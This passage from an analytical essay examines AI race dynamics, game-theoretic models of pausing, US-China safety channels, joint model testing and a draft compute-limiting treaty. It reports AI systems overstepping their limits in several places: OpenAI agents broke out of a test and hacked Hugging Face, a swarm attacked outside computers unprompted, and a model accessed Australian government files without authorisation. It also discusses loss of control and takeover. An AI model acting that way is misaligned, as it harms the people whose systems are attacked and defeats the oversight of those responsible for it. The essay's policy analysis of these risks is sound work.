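*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about knowledge of a rival's progress. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that research. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, they hold back without any outside rule, because a disaster would end both firms' profits. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last. Restraint is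 harder if each firm can hide its progress for a while, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

The two models give different results because Armstrong's teams choose once and can't react to each other. Governments and companies can react, so Fudenberg and Koh are probably closer to the truth about the effects of knowledge. That makes secrecy a bigger concern, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing tends to encourage secrecy.

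### Does merging into blocs help?

Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, partly because joint projects build trust. But if the mergers create blocs, some increase in enmity seems likely, since blocs exist partly to withhold things from outsiders. In the model, when no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, the risk of disaster depends only on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. Going from five national efforts to two blocs therefore lowers the risk unless enmity grows to more than two and a half times its earlier level. For example, five countries with an enmity of 0.3 would face a 33 percent chance of disaster, while two blocs with an enmity of 1 would face 50 percent.

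A more practical problem is that companies within a bloc would still compete with each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would do so even if every country joined Pax Silica. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this kind of race, which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

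| Labs | Time to get through this period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common limit on research | 69 months | 6% |

Gan takes the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It is an assumption, so the table is not a forecast, but it is useful for comparing racing with a common rule. When three labs race, each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, but keeps all the benefit of a better chance at winning the market. A racing lab would accept another month of delay only if the month removed 33 times as much risk as it would need to if the labs decided together.

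More safety work helps less than we might expect, because the labs respond by going faster. If each of the three labs had to put 25 percent of its compute into safety rather than 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent.

So a bloc could improve safety most by holding its own developers to a common speed limit. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. One objection to an American speed limit is that foreign developers wouldn't follow it, and Gan's model doesn't include foreign developers.

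### The case for a democratic lead

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered an answer to that objection in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente", in effect an AI bloc of democracies, that would secure the AI supply chain, keep chips from its adversaries and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote his hope that it could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep their advantage.

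The safety argument for the entente is that a country with a secure lead can be more careful. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he supported export controls but was still worried about a race, particularly if the United States and China were equally matched. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that such a lead would help efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety.

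Armstrong's model gives some support to the idea that a larger lead allows more safety. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the safety level from 0.2 to 0.8. But keeping chips from a rival to widen the lead may also make the rival, and perhaps the leader, more hostile. If enmity doubled from 0.5 to 1, a lead of 0.4 would allow a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.8. The leader also has to use its lead to take precautions, and it may be tempted to extend the lead instead.

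The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, considers the entente fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one thinks of China. He argues that no one can win a race to build uncontrollable AI, because a coalition that built it first would lose power to it just as surely as its rivals would.

The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone will be able to control superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues explain that people who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the others assume that its builders will be able to control it. People who expect extinction agree about how powerful the technology will be but don't think the methods for controlling it will be ready in time. In the terms of the racing model, Tegmark doubts that anyone can yet achieve a high s, however large their lead.

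Amodei has since moved some way towards Tegmark's position. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for slowing the improvement of AI models because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers without being asked to. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well. But he still wants the democracies to stay ahead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insists a slowdown must not let China overtake, and that he supports tighter restrictions on chips and on copying American models.

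Whether the United States can slow down and still stay ahead depends on how large its lead is and how quickly a slowdown would use it up. The current lead, about half a year, is shorter than the year or two Amodei wants. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers would slow down somewhat too. Suppose learning from American models is worth six months of progress to them. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. This delay would allow more testing but wouldn't slow development inside the companies. Limits on computing power would slow it, and ChinaTalk expects them to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

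Ordinary safety rules would affect the race much less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the effect of the concrete measures that safety advocates have asked for at perhaps 1 or 2 percent, compared with a roughly tenfold American advantage in compute. These are one writer's rough numbers, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for such rules to decide the race.

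### When would a country choose to pause?

In Armstrong's model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) drops that assumption, and pausing can then be in a country's own interest. In its model, two countries each choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Two of the seven authors work at Tegmark's institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence.

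A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its system, both countries lose C. A country that races is more likely to win, but its system has a 15 percent chance of escaping control, a figure loosely based on surveys of researchers. The other variables are the gap in capability between the two countries and σ, the uncertainty about whether and how superintelligence can be built. With more uncertainty, the gap and any extra speed have less effect on who wins.

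A country will keep to a pause that its rival is also keeping if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × q − 1

and it will pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × q − 1

Here s is the chance that a racer's system stays under control, which is 85 percent, B is (1 − s)/σ, and q is the rival's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice. For two equal countries with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5 and q is 0.5. The first threshold is then 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6, and the second is about 8.9.

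If both governments think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, both will race. If they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, both will pause regardless of what the other does. Between those values, each prefers to pause if it trusts the other to do the same, so this is the range where agreements and ways of checking them would matter. Roussel and colleagues also describe a fourth case, in which a leader with a large enough advantage pauses and the country behind it races to catch up.

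The same formulas show what moves the thresholds:

| Situation | C needed to keep to a shared pause | C needed to pause while the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal countries, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Country ahead by 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Country behind by 0.1 | 2.8 | 13.4 |

The last two rows (again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1) weaken the case for the entente. A lead makes the country in front more willing to pause but the country behind less willing. The country behind will probably lose unless it gambles, and its gamble can cause a disaster only if it wins. A shared pause between equals is stable once C reaches 1.6, but with this gap C has to reach 2.8. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes a related criticism of Amodei's plan, arguing that in this model the country behind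 stops when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. A larger lead could still help for reasons the model leaves out, for instance if China concluded that it had no chance of winning and asked to negotiate.

A more basic weakness of the model is that its formulas still produce a winner when both countries pause, and that winner gets a perfectly safe superintelligence. Pausing in the model is therefore closer to an agreement to develop AI only with full precautions than to a ban, under which neither country would get superintelligence. The countries in the model also choose only once, and both know how bad a disaster would be.

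In practice, the decision depends on how bad the people in charge think an AI disaster would be. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and the new government safety institutes as signs that concern is rising, but accept that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present. The polls they cite are American, however, and the American president isn't persuaded. According to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), Donald Trump said in September that people were warning of "things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins". In this model, the second remark corresponds to a W close to 1, the value that makes a pause hardest.

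### Could a divided world be safer?

One possible advantage of having several separate AI efforts is that rival blocs duplicate each other's work, so everyone progresses more slowly. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be twice as far behind if it couldn't follow American developers. This supports the argument for the country that is behind, but doesn't show that the leader would slow down. In Gan's model, halving a lab's research compute delays the end of the dangerous period by only about four months, from 18 to 22. Adding a rival makes each lab race harder, which could easily cancel out that delay.

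Separate systems might also fail in different ways, but how much this helps depends on the kind of failure. Suppose each of five systems has a 10 percent chance of failing, independently of the others (invented numbers again). If a disaster happens only when all five fail, its probability is 0.001 percent. Hospitals that can switch to another model when theirs breaks down are in this situation. If one failure is enough, as it would be with the escape of a very powerful AI, the probability is 41 percent.

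The systems aren't very independent either. Chinese developers train their models partly on the answers of American models, and may copy their flaws along with their abilities. Amodei writes that incidents similar to the one with OpenAI's agents, though less severe, have happened across the industry. Having several systems can also create new dangers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes harms that arise when systems interact, even though no single system is at fault.

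The better argument for division is that rivals limit each other's power. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman has named two main risks of advanced AI: losing control of it, and one person or company gaining too much power through it. When Washington cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026, customers could turn to Chinese ones, which they couldn't have done if a single coalition had controlled every good model. But this protection may not last. If the first bloc to build superintelligence could overpower all the others, having several contenders would only make it less certain which one ended up in charge.

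### What governments and companies have done

The United States is the clearest example of a government loosening its rules in the name of a race. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring AI developers to share safety test results with the government. His administration's AI plan that July, titled *Winning the Race*, called for removing regulations that slowed AI development. The EU's postponement of parts of its AI Act is a much weaker example, because the official reasons were practical.

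When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Washington's response was again about China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed into regulation, "we will lose the race to China", as WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports. Trump wrote that AI needed no guardrails apart from a strong and smart president. It's hard to know how much the rivalry influenced them, since politicians who oppose regulation for other reasons, such as economic growth or distrust of the companies' motives, could use China as a convenient argument. About two weeks later, the White House signed the accord on safety controls and audits.

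China also responded with suspicion. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of governing the technology. That reading wasn't unreasonable, since Amodei had called for slowing down and tightening chip controls in the same essay.

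Companies have shown more restraint than the simplest racing models predict. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic had also limited the release of Mythos earlier in the year. Altman also said OpenAI had discussed pausing some tests for safety reasons. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited internet access.

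These were real sacrifices, but an eleven-day pause after an accident is weak evidence that a company would give up its lead. The companies may also have had other motives, such as avoiding liability. David Sacks, the presidential adviser, told them to "go ahead" and slow down if their models frightened them, but pointed out that they could be liable for enormous damages if a product enabled a serious cyberattack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less careful one, and finds limited evidence that voluntary safety measures work in the long term. Amodei himself now wants legislation, and the principles he proposed for it include a speed limit on AI that improves itself (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

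Experiments can separate these motives better than news reports can, though only in a simplified setting. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind their opponent were more likely to choose unsafe development. The researchers noticed this pattern while exploring their data and had not planned to test for it. Every version of the game included a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would behave without one. The players also risked only their own results, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone.

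If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, the restraint of OpenAI and Anthropic is less reassuring than it looks. Both companies were ahead when they slowed down, and a company or country that was losing might not do the same.

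## Can rival blocs still share warnings, tests and limits?

Rival blocs can share warnings and some ways of testing AI, because these give away little that the other side could use. Limits on AI development are much harder to share, since each side has to let the other check what its chips are doing. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but in mid-November the channel still wasn't working.

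### Warnings between Washington and Beijing

When an AI system escapes its developer's control and attacks someone, the victim may wrongly blame a foreign government. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. If agents like these got into China's power grid, Beijing might well suspect the American government, and both governments would want Beijing to learn the truth within hours. A channel for such warnings can be useful even between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

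At a three-day summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a similar channel for AI incidents and planned an AI dialogue for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump immediately set limits, saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he didn't want to open American AI up to China. He also claimed a lead of at least a year. In mid-November VOA relayed a Reuters report that the channel was not yet operational and that senior officials were still contacting each other directly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to use their next talks, in Shenzhen, to work out how to warn each other and share ways of testing advanced systems.

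Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments described the result differently. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's Xinhua news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had told Trump they should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. China's official summary also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

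These accounts don't contradict each other, but only Bessent's contains a rule, and neither government put that rule in a written statement after the talks. The rule also depends on what counts as a "major" operation, but it is still some progress. In February 2026 the United States and China both refused to sign a non-binding pledge on military AI that 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain supported, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*. A 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

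Rivalry makes warnings harder mainly because a government that admits an accident gives the other side an argument against it. In the same interview, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official who reported an escaped model would support that claim. Either side could also suspend the channel over an unrelated dispute, as China did in 2024 when it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. A channel would be more dependable if technical staff ran it every day and didn't need a minister's permission to contact the other side.

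### What allies tell each other

Allies don't always get prompt warnings either. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The breach had happened in June, but Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't learn of it until September. Australia's alliance with the United States and its membership of Pax Silica didn't help, because the information started with a company. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents would therefore improve warnings more than another agreement between governments would. Chatham House reports that Britain is considering such a law.

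The United States shared a more sensitive warning with Britain in late 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government first, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it affected algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate threat.

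Because the British agency belonged to a close ally, it could confirm the finding publicly while the method stayed secret, which made the warning more credible to everyone else. A full briefing for Beijing would have been much riskier, because China could have used the weaknesses to read other countries' messages. But every capable government still learned from the public warning that there was something to find. For discoveries like this one, rival blocs can share a general warning, but probably not the details.

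Britain and its allies already have secure channels for such details through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In October, Britain and Canada agreed to use these channels for sensitive reporting on AI security and to explore coordinated tests and staff exchanges, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026).

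### Testing each other's models

The main group for joint testing is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China wasn't a founding member. But the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which had mostly Chinese contributors, lists the network among the world's efforts to govern AI. Kenya has since joined WAICO, so the network's members don't all belong only to the American camp.

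In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers evaluated Meta's Llama 3.1. The model was a convenient starting point because its weights are open, so nobody needed Meta's permission to run it. Part of the aim was to learn how to test together, since institutes can get different results on the same model if they phrase questions or score answers differently. Later exercises covered other languages and AI agents.

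Closed models are harder to share, even between the United States and Britain. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* said this was the policy for every new frontier model, and that Washington wanted to secure American systems first. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but didn't get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

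Washington reversed its request within weeks, according to an 11 October Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The American concern was reasonable, because a model that can find flaws in software could also find them in American government systems. But a delay of a few weeks matters a lot when testing has to happen before a release. Britain's access depends on the companies' goodwill and on Washington not objecting, and no treaty guarantees either.

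Governments in rival blocs can share methods for testing AI models without sharing the models. For example, American and Chinese testers could agree on how to measure whether a model helps people make a virus, then each test their own models in private. This would give both sides better tests, but neither could be sure that the other was reporting its results honestly. They would also have to keep some questions secret, since a developer could train its model to pass a test it had seen, and a detailed test about viruses may contain dangerous knowledge.

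Open-weight models also help rival blocs learn about each other's systems. American and British testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 without China's cooperation, but Chinese testers can't examine the weights of the best American models. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, each bloc would know less about the other's most dangerous systems.

### Standards that work on both sides

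A warning is useful only if both sides mean the same thing by "incident". Suppose one bloc reports any case where an AI system gets unauthorised access to a computer, and the other reports only cases where somebody is hurt. The first bloc might take the second's silence as proof that nothing had happened, or as dishonesty.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technical from regulatory interoperability. Technical interoperability means that different systems can connect and exchange data. Regulatory interoperability means that different governments' rules deliberately overlap, for instance because they use the same standard. The distinction matters for safety because each kind can exist without the other. Two countries could use the same format for incident reports but disagree about which incidents a company must report, or they could require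 the same tests but record the results in ways that can't be compared.

Companies already face too many standards to follow easily. Faveri and Shank's group cites a collection of more than 1,400 related to AI, and describes companies that don't know which to comply with or whom to hire to check their compliance. Rival blocs could make this worse, particularly if WAICO writes standards that suit Chinese suppliers. International companies could also choose the country with the weakest rules.

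Standards can survive a good deal of political hostility. American and Chinese experts both sit on the joint ISO and IEC committee for international AI standards. Governments also don't have to adopt the same law. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, argued in November for closer technical exchanges on assessing risks while accepting that countries would supervise models differently, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Common definitions and measurements are probably the best place to start, because they don't commit anyone to slowing down. They would also make it easier to tell later whether someone had broken a stricter agreement.

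### The call by 20 countries

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint statement that 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission also signed. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is less than a page long and makes three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access.
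- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted testing.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

Belonging to one bloc didn't stop governments from agreeing on a safety text with members of the other. Of the 20 signatories, eight belong to Pax Silica (Australia, Finland, Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) and three belong to WAICO (Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, which is in both). The other ten, including Canada, Spain and Türkiye, belong to neither.

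They could agree partly because the text commits them to so little. It isn't binding, sets no technical thresholds and creates no agency, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), a Greek article based on a Politico interview, reports that the organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, wants the United States and China to join. He would personally prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but left the form open because some governments distrust the UN.

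The statement's main weakness is that none of its signatories is home to a leading frontier developer. An adviser quoted by BetaKit said at an event in Ottawa in June that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". Matthias Spielkamp of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch makes a different criticism in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argues that a world agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already use existing laws, including those against hacking, to hold developers liable. His argument is a good reason to enforce those laws now, but they wouldn't bind a developer in China.

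Britain's absence was the most surprising, since it hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and has one of the best testing institutes. In Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, Darren Jones, a former minister who wanted Britain to sign, says Britain wants to stay close to Washington partly because its institute has special access to American models. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that the government feared formal agreements could alienate the White House. If so, Britain gained very little by staying out, because the American request to withhold new models from the British institute became public the same week.

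Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to conclude an AI safety pact at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, but he would need both American and Chinese approval, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

France didn't sign the September statement either, but President Emmanuel Macron organised one that companies could join. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the Paris Call on 9 November. They promised to disclose known risks and build ways to shut their models down, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the agreement has no timetable or penalties, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained about its weak enforcement. But it does cover some of the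 companies that build frontier models, which couldn't join the September statement.

### Limits that inspectors could check

The most detailed plan for a binding limit is a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing models.

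The treaty would limit the number of operations used to train a model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Free |

The proposed ban would apply at a very low level of training compute. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and the ban would prohibit training another model with that much compute. California's threshold for a frontier model is a hundred times higher than the ban's.

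To enforce the limits, governments would find existing chips, track new ones and move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored data centres. The treaty would also restrict research that makes training much more efficient, and use interviews and whistleblower protections to help detect violations.

The two numbers fit together. An H100 working at half its top speed does about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them would need

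10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds

or about four years, to reach the banned level. Somebody who wanted to break the rule faster would need more chips, and larger groups are easier to find.

Verification makes this imaginable between rivals, because neither side has to believe the other's promises if its own inspectors can visit the data centres. But visits could expose trade secrets, and both countries may have chips at military sites that they don't want anyone to see. Scher's group accepts that the treaty would risk leaking sensitive information, that it would give up the American lead, and that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. Trump ruled out both slowing down and opening up in September, which suggests that the will was still missing a year later.

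### Why waiting makes limits harder

The draft treaty depends on conditions that may not last. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026), a paper by one of the treaty's co-authors, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Some concern where chips are made and kept. Most AI chips are now in relatively few large data centres, and very few factories make them. If chips spread to many countries, inspectors would have to search more places and more governments would have to agree. Barnett thinks diplomatic pressure, or the threat of force, could deal with a few states that refuse, but not with many that have large stocks of chips.

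Better training methods could be a bigger problem. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the lowest rate, it would fall by a factor of 27 in three years, so the 16 chips that now need four years to match a banned model would need less than two months. At the highest rate, they would need about 24 days after one year. A treaty would have to keep lowering its thresholds or stop the research that improves the methods.

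Barnett rates how hard each of the 15 problems would be to reverse. States' refusal to accept inspections counts as reversible, while continued progress in training methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model count as almost impossible to reverse. This suggests that the main danger of rival blocs is that they delay cooperation. If the United States and China didn't accept inspections until 2030, they couldn't undo what developers had discovered or released by then.

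Governments may already have missed part of their chance to limit AI by controlling training. Barnett argues that they should prevent the training of any model that can do much of the work of AI research, because once one exists they would also have to control who runs it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running one takes only a few. Amodei says AI has already begun to speed up its own development. Governments can still monitor large training runs, but the longer they wait, the less they will learn from doing so.

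### Do two blocs bargain more easily than many states?

Two parties should find it easier to agree than twenty. If each party had an independent 90 percent chance of accepting a text (an invented figure), the chance that all would accept it would be 81 percent for two parties and about 12 percent for twenty. Scher's group also expects a coalition led by the United States and China to bring in nearly every other country by offering access to AI infrastructure or, if necessary, imposing sanctions.

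The calculation treats each bloc as one party, which today's blocs aren't. The United States can't commit Japan or Germany to inspections through Pax Silica, and China can't commit Brazil through WAICO. If each member had to approve a treaty separately, the advantage would disappear. So the claim is about the US and Chinese governments, which could negotiate without blocs.

An agreement between only these two countries could still gain time. By the draft's estimate, an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. That is roughly the extra time Amodei wants. Every new country that gets close to the frontier would shorten that time. If a middle-power model succeeded, then whatever its other benefits, another government would have to agree.

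The United States and China would eventually need to include other countries' chips too. The 18 percent of AI compute outside the two countries amounts to roughly three million H100-equivalents, at least 30 times as many as Barnett thinks a frontier training run may need. American export law covers most of these chips, so Washington could make inspections a condition of new supplies without waiting for every country to sign a treaty.

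This is also the best argument for seeing blocs as a step towards wider limits. The November rule on remote access requires data-centre operators to find out who is using their chips, and treaty inspectors would need the same information. But export controls have also encouraged smuggling, which leaves no formal record of where the chips went. They have encouraged a separate Chinese chip industry too. Its large factories would be manageable if China were part of the treaty, but not if China sold chips freely to countries outside it.

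The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partly encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of it in 1967, during the Cold War, and almost every country has since joined. But France, an American ally, and China, a former Soviet one, stayed out until 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal, and all four now have nuclear weapons. The treaty also let the two leading nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas a limit on AI would have to bind the leading AI powers first.
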